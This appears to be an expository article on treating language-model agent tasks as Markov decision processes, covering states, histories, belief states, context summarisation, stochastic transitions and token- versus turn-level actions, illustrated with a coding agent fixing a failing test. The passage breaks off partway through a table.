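# Language model agent tasks as Markov decision processes, and the value of states and actions under a policy

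## Markov decision processes and language model agents

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of making a series of decisions under uncertainty. It describes a task by the situations that can arise (states), the choices available in each state (actions), the probability that an action in one state leads to another state, and a number that scores each step (the reward). Mathematicians and operations researchers developed the model in the 1950s for problems such as when to overhaul a machine. It later became the usual way to describe problems in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trying actions and receiving rewards. Researchers now also use it for language model agents, which are systems where a language model works through a task by repeatedly calling tools and reading the results.

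### The agent loop

For example, a user might ask a coding agent to get a failing test to pass in a software project. The agent can't do this in one step because, at the start, it hasn't seen the error message or the code that causes it.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex handles requests of this kind. The program around the model, which engineers call the harness, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a note on permissions and the working directory, and the user's message. The model answers either with a final message or with a request for a tool call, for instance a shell command. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a message for the user and no further tool call. One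 complete model output, together with the environment's reply, is a turn. (Bolin uses the word for the whole stretch from the user's message to the final answer, which can contain hundreds of tool calls.)

In one possible run on the failing test, the model first requests a run of the test, and the output contains an error trace that names a function. It opens the file with that function, replaces a few lines and runs the test again. The test still fails, with a different message. The model reads a second file, corrects its edit and reruns the test, which passes, and then submits. Models usually draw their outputs at random from a probability distribution, so on another attempt the same model with the same instruction might edit the wrong file first and never get the test to pass.

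### The elements of an MDP

Formally, an MDP is a tuple

$$\mathcal{M} = (S, A, P, R, \gamma, \rho_0).$$

In a Markov decision process, $S$ is the set of states and $A$ is the set of actions. The transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that the next state is $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. The reward function $R(s,a)$ assigns a number to taking action $a$ in state $s$. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number from 0 to 1, shrinks rewards that arrive later. The initial distribution $\rho_0$ gives the probability of starting in each state. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) use these six components for language agents that browse the web or call tools, but they caution that in many real settings nobody knows the reward function or can check it. For example, a web form may seem to go through without any sign of whether each field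 was right.

The tuple describes only the task. A policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, represents the agent by giving the probability of each action in each state. A language model fits this role fairly naturally because it already assigns a probability to every possible continuation of its input text. The policy here includes the model, its prompt, its sampling settings and the surrounding software, because changing any of these can change the probability of an action.

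Running a policy in an MDP produces a trajectory, $\tau = (s_0, a_0, r_0, s_1, a_1, r_1, \dots)$, where $r_t = R(s_t, a_t)$. The return from step $t$ is the discounted sum of the rewards from there to the end of the task:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

(Many texts write $r_{t+1}$ for the reward that follows $a_t$. Only the numbering differs.)

The table below shows how these ideas apply to the agent with the failing test. Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) made similar choices in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, where they trained a language model to resolve reported bugs in real software projects.

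| Element | Meaning | For the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| State, $s$ | The situation at a given step | The instruction and every command and output so far |
| Action, $a$ | What the agent does next | A model output that runs a shell command, opens a file, replaces some lines or submits the work |
| Transition, $P(s' \mid s,a)$ | How the world responds | The chance that a command prints a particular output, which then joins the record |
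| Reward, $R(s,a)$ | The score for a step | 1 for submitting code that passes the test, 0 for submitting code that fails it, 0 for every earlier step |
| Discount factor, $\gamma$ | The weight of later rewards | With $\gamma = 1$, a fix counts the same however many steps it took |
| Initial distribution, $\rho_0$ | How tasks begin | The draw of one project and one failing test from a collection |
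| Policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$ | How the agent picks actions | The language model with its prompt, sampling settings and harness |
| Trajectory, $\tau$ | One whole attempt | Everything from the instruction to the submission, with the rewards |
| Return, $G_t$ | What the rest of the attempt earns | With $\gamma = 1$, 1 if the attempt ends in a passing submission and 0 if it does not |
| Markov property | The current state and action settle the odds of what follows | Given the record and the next command, no other fact about the past changes the odds of the output |

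Files the agent has not opened also affect what happens, so Golubev and colleagues use a version of the Markov decision process in which the true state is hidden. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) also use this version in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*.

The last row of the table gives the model the "Markov" in its name. Written out, the property is

$$\Pr(s_{t+1} \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, s_t, a_t) = P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

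Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of their 2018 textbook on reinforcement learning, treat the Markov property as a restriction on the state rather than a claim that the past does not matter. The state must include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. Suppose the coding agent's state were only the latest tool output. After an edit, that output might be a bare confirmation that omits which lines changed. The output of the next test run depends on those lines, so the property would fail. It holds when the state contains the whole record. *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization* (2025) defines the state this way, forming the next state by attaching the latest action and observation to the old one, $s_{t+1} = (s_t, a_t, o_t)$. *Stabilizing On-Policy Targeted Guidance in Agentic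 Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also takes all previous observations and actions as the state.

### The probability of a trajectory

Together, an MDP and a policy determine how probable every possible attempt is. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a sequence is the probability of its first item times the probability of each later item given everything before it. The Markov property strips the world's terms down to the current state and action, and the policy by definition depends only on the current state. For an attempt of $T$ steps, what remains is

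$$p_\pi(\tau) = \rho_0(s_0) \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

The probability of a trajectory has no separate factor for the rewards, because $R$ determines them from the states and actions. For the coding agent, this probability is the probability of getting this task, times the probability that the model runs the test first, times the probability that the test prints this particular error trace, times the probability that the model then opens this file, and so on to the submission.

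The model determines the $\pi$ factors, and the environment determines $\rho_0$ and $P$. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) makes the general point that the environment alone determines the transition probabilities. An agent influences which transitions occur through its choice of what to run, but it has no influence on their probabilities once it has chosen.

This split is useful for training. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's weights $\theta$ so that attempts with a high return become more probable. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and since neither $\rho_0$ nor $P$ contains $\theta$, both drop out of the gradient:

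$$\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

A developer needs only samples of what the environment did, not a formula for the transition probabilities $P$. Nobody could write such a formula for a shell on an arbitrary software project.

Holding the policy fixed also simplifies things. Averaging the transition probabilities over the policy's choices gives the odds of moving from one state straight to the next,

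$$P^\pi(s' \mid s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a),$$

and no decisions are left in the problem. What remains is a chain of states with rewards along it, a Markov reward process. When someone asks how well an attempt by a particular agent is going, the question is about this chain.

The boundary between agent and environment is partly a matter of convention. Sutton and Barto count anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as environment, even a robot's motors. The boundary marks the limit of the agent's control, regardless of what it knows about the environment. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a technical report on a family of models from the Chinese company MiniMax, applies a strict version of this rule to language agents. It treats the language model alone as the policy and everything beyond the model's generated output as environment, including the tools and the harness, with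 its control flow and context management.

A harness may replace a long transcript with a summary, as Codex does when the conversation passes a set length. MiniMax treats this step as part of a transition, while a wider definition of the policy includes the harness and therefore the summarising. Both definitions give the same probability for a given run of commands and outputs, but rewriting the summariser changes the environment under MiniMax's definition and the policy under the wider one. MiniMax's definition suits training, where each state-action pair is a separate sample and the update works the same way whether the context was appended to, cut at the beginning or completely rewritten. The wider definition is more natural for comparing finished products, because users get the model and its harness together.

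### From machine maintenance to tool use

In *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, Richard Bellman (1954) described a physical system whose condition at any time is given by a set of state variables, and about which someone must make a series of decisions. In *A Markovian Decision Process*, Bellman (1957) named this kind of problem and gave the example of a machine that produces items, some of them defective, and sometimes breaks down. The machine's state lists, for each possible source of failure, the number of items produced since someone last checked that source. The operator can keep producing, inspect, or replace parts. Bellman split the expected cost of producing $N$ items into the cost of the present decision and the expected cost of producing the remaining $N-1$ items from whatever state follows.

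Ronald Howard (2002) recalled coming to the same kind of model through a problem from the retailer Sears, Roebuck, which wanted a policy for mailing its catalogues. The model had about fifty states and one transition per season, and the reward was the marginal profit minus the cost of the catalogues. A mailing also affected which state came next, so the policy with the highest immediate return was not the best one. Howard reports a predicted gain of a few percent in profitability, worth several million dollars a year. The work led him to policy iteration, a more direct method of finding the best policy. He published it in 1960 with artificial examples because the Sears problem was proprietary.

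Howard could compute his transition probabilities from the company's addressing system. In reinforcement learning, the system has no such figures and has to learn from the outcomes of its own actions. Chris Watkins formulated this problem as an MDP in 1989, and most of the field has done so since.

Researchers first applied Markov decision processes to language models to describe how they generate text. *Sequence Generation with Guider Network* (2018) treats the sentence generated so far as the state. *Teacher Forcing Recovers Reward Functions for Text Generation* (2022) gives the full mapping, in which the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word) and the transition appends it to the text. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) dates the start of large-scale use to InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI trained on human preferences in 2022. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) analyses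 this kind of training as a Markov decision process.

In these models of writing, appending a token has only one possible result, so every $P$ factor in the trajectory probability equals one and all the randomness comes from the policy. Golubev and colleagues call this a degenerate case because the environment gives no feedback. A coding agent does get feedback from its environment, and that feedback can vary. For example, a test that calls an external service may pass on one run and fail on the next. Researchers can still model a coding task without this interaction. Golubev and colleagues point to an earlier system, SWE-RL, that handled software bugs by having the model write a complete patch in a single pass, which makes the learning problem easier but removes the interaction. Researchers also choose whether to count a token or a whole model output as one action.

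### Why use it for agents

An agent's log contains commands, outputs and sometimes a final verdict. People who supervise or train the agent also want to know how well an attempt is going partway through and whether a particular step was good. The MDP gives both questions exact meanings. How well the attempt is going is the expected return from the current state when a given policy continues from there. How good a step was is measured by comparing the expected return after it with the policy's average return from the state where the step was taken.

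The final result of an attempt is a poor substitute for the value of a state or an action. Suppose the coding agent finds the faulty function quickly and then botches the edit. The return is zero for every step of that attempt, even though opening the right file raised the chance of success. In another attempt, the agent might delete a configuration file, restore it by luck and still pass. Distributing credit for a success among the many decisions that led to it is known as the credit-assignment problem, which Marvin Minsky described in 1961. The problem is severe for agents because their attempts can be long. In MiniMax's training, an attempt can run to 192,000 tokens with thousands of intermediate actions.

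A model can still learn a good deal from an attempt's final reward alone. Golubev and colleagues raised the share of tasks that an open model solved on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, from 11 to 39 percent. Fine-tuning on successful attempts accounted for about nine percentage points of the gain, and reinforcement learning for the rest. Their algorithm compared each attempt's reward with those of other attempts at the same task and gave every token in the attempt the same credit. The result is good evidence for training on returns, but it does not show how much exact credit for single steps would add.

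*State-Centric Decision Process* (2026) argues that agent logs lack the structure needed for such credit, because a log is a sequence of raw observations and actions with no explicit states or verified transitions. It proposes that the agent build its own MDP as it works, by committing before each action to a statement that the environment can prove false. For the coding agent, this might be "after this edit, the test no longer stops at the import". The objection seems too strong as a point about definitions, because calling the whole record the state already satisfies the definition of an MDP. It has more force as a practical complaint. Two attempts almost never produce the same record, so the same state rarely recurs, and nothing in the record marks which lines still matter for the outcome.

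## States and transitions

The state in an agent's task can be the record of the whole attempt or one of two other common options. The choice determines whether the Markov property holds and how often the same state recurs.

### Three candidates for the state

The full environment state is everything outside the agent that affects what happens next. For the agent with the failing test, this means every file in the project, the installed packages, the running processes and any outside service the test calls. For an agent that books travel, it includes the airline's database, the web server and the customer's wishes. The history is the task instruction and every action and observation so far. The effective context is the text the model reads at a given step. Early in a task it usually contains the whole history, but it no longer does once the harness cuts or summarises old text.

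| Candidate | For the coding agent | Markov? | Does it recur across attempts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment state | Files, packages, processes, outside services | For the environment's response, yes, but it leaves the agent's next action open | Sometimes |
| History | The instruction and every command and output | Yes | Almost never |
| Effective context | The text in front of the model now | Only if the harness has dropped nothing that matters | Somewhat more often |

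For a state to have a value, it must determine the probabilities of the agent's next action as well as the environment's response. The environment state alone determines the effect of a command, but not which command the model will choose. Suppose two attempts have reached exactly the same files and processes, but the model has read the error trace in only one of them. Any given command would have the same effect in both, but the model will probably choose different commands, so the chance of success differs.

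This problem does not arise in tasks where the agent sees the complete state. Li and colleagues give the example of text games that print it at every step, so a policy can depend on the current state alone. They contrast these with WebArena, a set of working websites on which an agent sees only the open tab or part of a page. An agent working on a software project also sees only part of the state.

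The standard model for such tasks is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which adds two elements to an MDP:

$$\langle S, A, P, R, \Omega, O, \gamma \rangle.$$

$S$ is now the set of hidden environment states, and $P$ and $R$ are defined on these states as before. $\Omega$ is the set of possible observations, and the observation function $O(o \mid s', a)$ gives the probability that the agent sees $o$ after action $a$ leads to hidden state $s'$. The model also includes an initial distribution $\rho_0$ over hidden states. For customer-facing agents, *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (Abichandani, Chong et al., 2026) includes database contents and user preferences in the hidden state. The agent observes what the user writes and what the tools return.

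### Why the history satisfies the Markov property

Any POMDP becomes an ordinary MDP if the history takes the place of the state. Write $h_t$ for the history at step $t$, and $o_{t+1}$ for the observation that follows action $a_t$. The next history is the old one with two items attached:

$$h_{t+1} = (h_t, a_t, o_{t+1}).$$

Once $h_t$ and $a_t$ are given, the only unknown part of $h_{t+1}$ is the observation. So the question is whether the odds of the observation depend on anything besides $h_t$ and $a_t$. Let $b_t(s) = \Pr(s_t = s \mid h_t)$ be the probability that the hidden state is $s$, given the history. Summing over the hidden states before and after the action gives

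$$\Pr(o_{t+1} = o \mid h_t, a_t) = \sum_{s} b_t(s) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a_t)\, O(o \mid s', a_t).$$

The right-hand side depends only on $h_t$ and $a_t$. The formula still uses $b_t(s)$ after the agent has picked its action, which is valid only if the choice adds no information about the hidden state. This condition holds because the model picks its action from the text in the history and its own random sampling.

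Earlier histories can't add anything either, since each of them is simply the beginning of $h_t$. Therefore

$$\Pr(h_{t+1} \mid h_0, a_0, \dots, h_t, a_t) = \Pr(h_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t),$$

which is the Markov property with histories as states. Rewards carry over in the same way. If a hidden set of tests grades the coding agent's submission, the reward depends on files the agent may never have read, but the expected reward $\sum_s b_t(s) R(s,a)$ is still a function of the history and the action.

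The argument holds even if the environment is complex and $P$ is unknown. It works because nothing is dropped from the history, so it shows very little about agents in particular. It does require the hidden state to start from the same distribution in every attempt. A sandbox with files left over from an earlier run violates this condition, because the probabilities of what follows a given history then depend on what ran before. The history must also record everything the policy reads, including any summary the harness inserts and any count of the remaining steps.

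### Histories and beliefs

The distribution $b_t$ in the derivation is called a belief state. It is a set of probabilities over hidden states, while the history is a list of things that happened. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, give the standard rule for updating it, which first predicts how the action changes the hidden state and then corrects for the new observation:

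$$b_{t+1}(s') = \frac{O(o_{t+1} \mid s', a_t) \sum_s P(s' \mid s, a_t)\, b_t(s)}{\Pr(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)}.$$

Suppose the failing test has one of two causes, a fault in the parser or a fault in the settings file, each with probability 0.5. The agent runs the test and gets an error trace that names a parser function. Such a trace appears 80 percent of the time when the parser is at fault and 20 percent of the time when the settings file is. Running the test changes nothing in the project, so only the correction step changes the probabilities. It raises the probability of a parser fault to $0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8$. If the agent then restores the settings file from a good copy, the prediction step moves the remaining 0.2 from "settings at fault" to "nothing at fault" before any new output arrives.

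Many histories lead to the same belief. For example, an agent that opens two files usually knows the same things whichever order it opens them in. Chattopadhayay and Halder prove that the belief is the coarsest summary that can be updated one step at a time and that predicts hidden states and observations as well as the history does. The belief can be computed from any other such summary. The history determines the belief only for someone who knows $P$, $O$ and $\rho_0$. The literature on agents sometimes blurs the distinction between the two. Abichandani and colleagues, for example, write that the history "serves as the belief state".

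In a POMDP, there is always a best policy that depends only on the belief, and its value also depends only on the belief. But Chattopadhayay and Halder observe that two histories with the same belief can differ in order, length or wording, and that a language model may then act differently. If it does, its chance of finishing the task can also differ. So the value of a state under a particular language model depends in general on the history, not only on the belief.

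Chattopadhayay and Halder's remedy is a separate program that computes the belief and shows the model nothing else. The program needs a full table of probabilities for the environment, and they tested it on two small problems where they could write one down, with 40 paired runs in the main comparison. Other researchers have the model write its belief as text. In *ABBEL* (2025), the model rewrites a plain-language belief after every step and acts on that instead of the history. *Agent-BRACE* (2026) splits the belief into separate claims with stated probabilities. *PABU* (2026) trains one model both to keep such a text and to act on it, on the grounds that nobody knows the exact mapping from histories to beliefs in practice. The models use these texts as belief states, but the texts are not guaranteed to match what the updating rule would give.

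### The price of a state that only grows

A history grows at every step and almost never recurs in another attempt, so a developer who wants to estimate the average outcome from a given history usually has only one observed outcome.

*Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (He, Feng et al., 2026) measures how often steps share the same state, and how often they also share the states before it. The paper trains a small language model on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks played through text, and WebShop, a simulated online shop, with eight attempts at each task. In ALFWorld, 97 percent of steps shared their current state with at least one other step, but only 19 percent did when the four preceding states also had to match. In WebShop, the share fell from 90 to 9 percent. Both environments are small and reply in stock phrases, and four steps are far fewer than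 a whole history, so matches should be much rarer for a coding agent.

One response is to ignore the past and compare all steps that share a current state. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) does this, but acknowledges that identical states may be hard to find in complex environments, where the method falls back on comparing whole attempts. Even when matches are plentiful, *BLPO* (2026) points out that steps with the same current observation can be at different stages of the task. For example, a household agent has to put a cold apple on a table. In some attempts it reaches the fridge holding an apple, and in others it arrives still looking for one. If the observation mentions only the fridge, all these steps look the same. The agent tends to cool the apple when it has one and walk away when it doesn't, so comparing the two actions gives cooling credit for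 the earlier success of finding the apple.

He et al. found this kind of bias when they compared estimates from loosely matched steps with estimates from steps whose recorded context also matched. Training only on the closely matched steps failed because there were too few of them. Their method averages over several levels of matching. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model that could see two earlier steps, success on unfamiliar household tasks rose from about 85 percent with matching on the current state alone to about 90 percent with their method. The method made almost no difference on those tasks with a 7-billion-parameter model.

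### Experiments with puzzles whose states are known

Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, first tested how much a compact state helps on a toy problem called a combination lock. The lock has ten states in a row and two actions. The correct action moves the agent to the next state, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. The agent loses one point for every move until it reaches the goal. They trained two small neural networks, neither of them a language model. One received the current state as input, and the other received the list of all earlier actions. The network with states learned the combination within 30,000 training steps, while the network with action lists still hadn't reached the goal after 800,000.

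Either input is enough to determine the right move, so the gap comes from how much each network has to learn. The network with states has ten cases to learn. The network with action lists has 1,023 different lists of nine moves or fewer, plus any longer ones, and has to learn that many of them lead to the same state.

Yuan and Xie then trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, on three puzzles: Sudoku, Sokoban (pushing boxes onto targets in a maze) and Futoshiki (filling a number grid with inequality signs between cells). The model made one move at a time and received a reward of 1 for a solved puzzle and 0 otherwise. One version was given the starting board and the moves made since. Another was given only the current board, which a separately trained model predicted after each move at test time. A third was given every board and move so far. The table gives the percentage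 of attempts that solved the puzzle.

| What the model saw | Sudoku | Sokoban | Futoshiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| The starting board and the moves made | 92.3 | 2.5 | 0.2 |
| Every board and every move so far | 91.1 | 57.4 | 44.4 |
| The current board only | 97.1 | 76.1 | 75.0 |

(The paper's more detailed results differ by about a point for the model that saw only moves.)

The middle row is more relevant to agents than the top row, because a tool-using agent's history normally contains its observations as well as its actions. Showing the model the boards accounted for about three quarters of the gain from the top row to the bottom row on Sokoban, and about three fifths on Futoshiki. Removing the past accounted for the rest. That is still a large effect, given that the model in the middle row already had all the information in the bottom row. On a harder set of Sokoban puzzles, however, the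 middle and bottom rows were nearly equal, at 30.2 and 31.6 percent.

Yuan and Xie also barred the models from reasoning before a move. They explain that when the base model reasons freely, it often works out future boards in its reasoning text, which would have made the comparison less clear. But a language model would ordinarily use reasoning to reconstruct the board from a list of moves, so the experiment doesn't measure how large the gap is for a model that can think before it acts.

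Yuan and Xie bound how far a trained policy falls short of the best one. When the states are action lists, the bound depends on how well the training runs cover the lists that the best policy would produce. The number of possible lists grows exponentially with the number of steps $H$. When the true states are used, the bound depends instead on how well the runs cover those states. If a learned model predicts the states and is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step, the bound gains a term of $2H^3\varepsilon$. The return in their setting is at most $H$, so the bound is uninformative for a ten-step task unless the model is wrong less than once in 200 steps, or once in 20,000 for a hundred-step task.

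The state is easier to define for the puzzles than for open-ended tasks. A Sudoku board contains all that matters for the next move and fits in a few lines. For debugging, Yuan and Xie suggest a snapshot of the current code with the relevant execution logs. Someone still has to decide which logs are relevant, and a large project won't fit in a prompt. The snapshot also omits what the agent has tried and ruled out, unless the agent wrote it down. The results are good evidence that a compact state makes learning easier when a correct one exists, but not that one can be found for an arbitrary software project or that training with an incorrect one would beat training on the history.

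### States that agents and programs build

*State-Centric Decision Process* argues that text environments don't come with such a state because what counts as a useful state depends on the goal. If two histories differ in what the shopping basket holds, the difference matters to an agent that is checking out but not to one that is summarising a web page. A description detailed enough for every possible goal would end up close to the full history. This explains why nobody has a general-purpose compact state for web browsing, but the argument is weaker for a single task, where the instruction fixes the goal at the start.

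In the paper's alternative, the agent takes the checkable statements it commits to from a plan that ends with the goal. The agent picks an action to make the next statement true, and a separate call to the language model checks the result against the plan. If the result satisfies one or more statements in a row, those statements become the new certified states and the agent moves on. Otherwise, the agent tries another action, and after several failures it rewrites the rest of the plan.

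The paper also offers a proof that the resulting states are Markov, where the state is the latest certified statement together with the rest of the plan. The proof assumes that the environment's response depends on the past only through these two things, which is already most of the conclusion. This assumption can fail. For example, one attempt might satisfy the statement "the test no longer stops at the import" by correcting the import, and another by deleting it. The certified statement and the plan are the same in both cases, but the next test run will go differently.

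Used to prompt GPT-4, the method scored 59.2 on ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, against 47.9 for the best earlier method that needed no training. Its lead was largest on long tasks. But the states are only as reliable as the checker, whose certification of the goal agreed with a correct final answer 79 percent of the time on one set of questions that require facts from several documents, and 60 percent on another. The benchmark scores don't test whether the states are Markov, and the paper leaves estimating the values of the states to later work.

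*Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues, 2026) uses an ordinary program to compute the state. At each step the program takes the old state, the last action and the new observation, and returns the new state. The agent sees this state and the task instruction but not the history. A language model proposes and revises candidate programs, and the search keeps those that shorten the input while the agent retains at least 90 percent of its success with the full history. For a household task of fetching an object and putting it somewhere, the best program kept a list of places searched, the agent's location, what it was holding and which phase of the task it had reached. This cut the average input from 281 to 82 tokens per step, and success on new instances fell from 100 to 96 percent.

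The savings varied a lot by task. The input shrank by only 7 percent when the agent had to find and place two objects, and it grew by 5 percent for a set of physics experiments about forces. In both cases, the search produced a state close to a list of recent events. Across all ten kinds of task and three evaluation runs, average success was 1.7 percentage points higher than with the full history (95 percent confidence interval: −1.8 to 5.3). So compact states exist for some tasks beyond puzzle boards, but each program fits one kind of task, and the search needs repeated practice runs on it.

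Chittepu and colleagues require only that an abstraction preserve overall success. Stricter definitions require the same action values or the same choice of actions. An agent that reads the program's state may act differently from the original, doing better in some situations and worse in others, and still succeed equally often. A developer judging how well an attempt is going therefore can't assume that the two agents have the same chance of success at every step.

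### When the harness cuts or summarises the context

Long tasks often require shortening the history, even when no good state has been found. *ACM* (2026) describes several ways to do this. When the context nears a set length, ReSum calls a separate model and replaces the old turns with a paragraph. The agent can't retrieve the originals afterwards. SUPO summarises at fixed intervals during training. AgentFold lets the agent decide when to collapse a stretch of past turns into a record of what it explored, what it concluded and what remains open.

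A context that contains the complete history is a sufficient statistic of the hidden state, meaning that it holds all the available information about that state, though the state may remain uncertain. *SIRI* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) states that the effective context is generally not a sufficient statistic, but this is true only when the harness has dropped something that bears on the outcome.

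The policy still has a value at every history when the harness shortens the context. Let $c(h)$ be the context that the harness builds from history $h$. The model's choice depends on $c(h)$, which depends on $h$, so $h$ still determines the probabilities of everything that follows. (If a language model writes the summary by random sampling, the history must also include the summary, like an observation.) *Agent-R1* (2025), like MiniMax, includes the context-building rule in the transition.

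The difficulty comes when someone writes the value as a function of the context alone. Let $V^\pi(h)$ be the expected return from history $h$ under policy $\pi$. The value attached to a context $x$ is then an average over all the histories that look like $x$:

$$\bar{V}^\pi(x) = \sum_{h:\, c(h) = x} \Pr{}_{\!\pi}(h \mid x)\, V^\pi(h).$$

Suppose the coding agent's shortened context contains a summary of its work so far: it has edited the parser, and the test still fails. In three quarters of the attempts that reach this context, the settings file is intact and the agent succeeds with probability 0.8. In the other quarter, the agent deleted the settings file before the context was shortened, the summary omits the deletion, and the agent succeeds with probability 0.2. The value of the context is $0.75 \times 0.8 + 0.25 \times 0.2 = 0.65$, although the chance of success in any one of these attempts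 is either 0.8 or 0.2.

The average also depends on how often the agent reaches the context through each history. If training makes early deletions rarer, so that only one attempt in ten has lost the file, the value of the same context rises to 0.74, even though the agent's later behaviour and the chance of success from either history haven't changed. A predictor of success fitted to the old mixture will now be wrong.

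Comparisons between actions are more reliable. The model can't distinguish the two kinds of history, so it chooses each action with the same probability in both. Actions taken from exactly the same effective context therefore have the same mixture of hidden circumstances, and comparing their average results is fair. The comparison in the fridge example was biased because it used less information than the policy did. The agent could read in its context whether it had the apple, but the grouping was based only on the fridge.

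How much can a summary cost? Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026), in *MaxIM*, derived a bound for an agent that carries a summary $z_t$ of limited length. Let $Y_t$ be the facts that matter for the task, such as the answers to questions that someone will ask after the agent has read a long document. Let $I(Y_t; H_t \mid z_t)$ be the information about $Y_t$ that is in the history $H_t$ but missing from the summary, measured in nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). If rewards lie between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, then

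$$\mathbb{E}\,\big|V^*(H_t) - V^*(z_t)\big| \le \frac{\sqrt{2}\, R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2} \sqrt{\sup_k I(Y_k; H_k \mid z_k)},$$

where $V^*$ is the best achievable expected return from the history or from the summary. The loss goes to zero as the missing information does, which supports training a summariser to keep whatever helps predict $Y_t$. As an estimate of the actual loss, the bound is very loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a hundredth of a nat missing, it allows a loss of about 1,400 times $R_{\max}$, although no two returns can differ by more than 200 times $R_{\max}$. At $\gamma = 1$, it gives no limit at all. It also concerns the best possible policy and not the value of a particular model.

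Jeong and colleagues also note that a detail missing from one summary is gone from all later ones unless the agent observes it again. A coding agent can often reopen a file to recover its contents, but it can't easily rediscover that it deleted something. Household experiments by Chittepu and colleagues give some idea of how much such losses can affect performance. They tested a summariser called ACON, whose instructions come from comparing successful and failed attempts. With its summaries, success fell from 90 to 42 percent on the two-object task and from 74 to 25 percent on a heating task, but rose from 76 to 83 percent on a cooling task. Each figure rests on about thirty test instances, so the exact sizes are uncertain, but the two drops are too large for noise alone to explain.

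### Random and changing transitions

The environment's replies make an agent's transitions less certain than those of a model that only writes text. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) models this difference by allowing a transition to be random only after the token that ends an output, when a user's message or a tool's result enters the context.

The amount of randomness varies with the environment. Reading an unchanged file gives the same text every time, but running a test that calls an outside service can give different results. A simulated user's replies can also vary, because the user is usually another language model that samples them. Li and colleagues count live websites as nondeterministic because pop-ups and constant updates make the result of a click hard to predict. Abichandani and colleagues note that floating-point arithmetic and hardware differences can change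 a model's output even when the history is fixed and sampling is turned off. That variation belongs to the policy, since it affects which action the agent takes, not what the action does.

Several papers describe agents' transitions as deterministic, but they don't all mean the same thing. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which concerns software agents, calls its transition function deterministic because the next state is the old context with the action and observation appended. Abichandani and colleagues use the same wording. Appending is deterministic, but the observation can still be random, so the transition from one history to the next can be random too. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) explicitly makes the stronger assumption that the environment's execution and feedback involve no randomness. Yuan and Xie assume determinism in their proofs, and consider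 it natural for logic puzzles, code editing and mathematical proofs.

A deterministic environment can look random to an agent that sees only the history. When the agent opens a file for the first time, the file's contents are already fixed, but the history is compatible with many possible contents. If a developer reruns one fixed project in an identical container, the same commands always give the same outputs. But someone estimating the value of a history across many projects must treat the output as uncertain, because their belief covers many possible hidden states. Assuming determinism is therefore more reasonable when the question is about repeated attempts at a single task.

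When the assumption fails, the value of an action is no longer the value of whatever state happened to follow it. Suppose the coding agent runs a test that calls an unreliable service. With probability 0.7 the service responds and the agent's chance of finishing is 0.9, and with probability 0.3 it times out and the chance is 0.4. With no reward until the end and no discounting, the value of running the test is

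$$0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.75.$$

A method that assumes determinism would give a value of 0.9 after one attempt and 0.4 after another, and so credit or blame the agent for the state of the network. Averaging over many attempts removes the error, but the measurements on household tasks and shopping suggest that many attempts from the same history are hard to obtain. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* identifies the same problem in methods that infer a reward from a trained model's probabilities. Their formulas replace the expected value of the next state with the value of a single next state, which works for writing text but fails when users and tools reply. Because of randomness, repeating the same commands also may not return an environment to an earlier state.

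Transition probabilities can also change over time. A command that worked in March may fail in April because a website changed its layout or a package repository released a new version. Including the date and the condition of the outside world in the hidden state makes the probabilities fixed again, but the history is then Markov only if it records the date or if every attempt draws its date from the same distribution. Expanding the state doesn't help much with prediction, because runs from March contain no examples of what the site does in April. A developer can avoid the problem by freezing the environment in a container with fixed package versions, but the resulting values then describe the frozen copy.

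## Tokens, turns and longer stretches as actions

A history grows by one action and one reply at a time, so how it divides into steps depends on what counts as an action. A language model writes one token at a time, but a shell or website responds only to complete commands. Researchers therefore model the same task either as a token-level MDP, in which each token is an action, or as a turn-level MDP, in which each complete model output is an action.

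### One exchange at both levels

Suppose a user asks the coding agent which port a server uses. The agent opens the configuration file, reads "port = 8080", answers "8080" and receives a reward of 1. To keep the example short, we treat "open", "config" and "8080" as single tokens. In the table, $x$ is the question, $o$ is the text of the file, and $e$ is the token that ends an output.

| Level | State | Action | Next state | Reward |
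|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn | $x$ | open config $e$ | $x$ open config $e$ $o$ | 0 |
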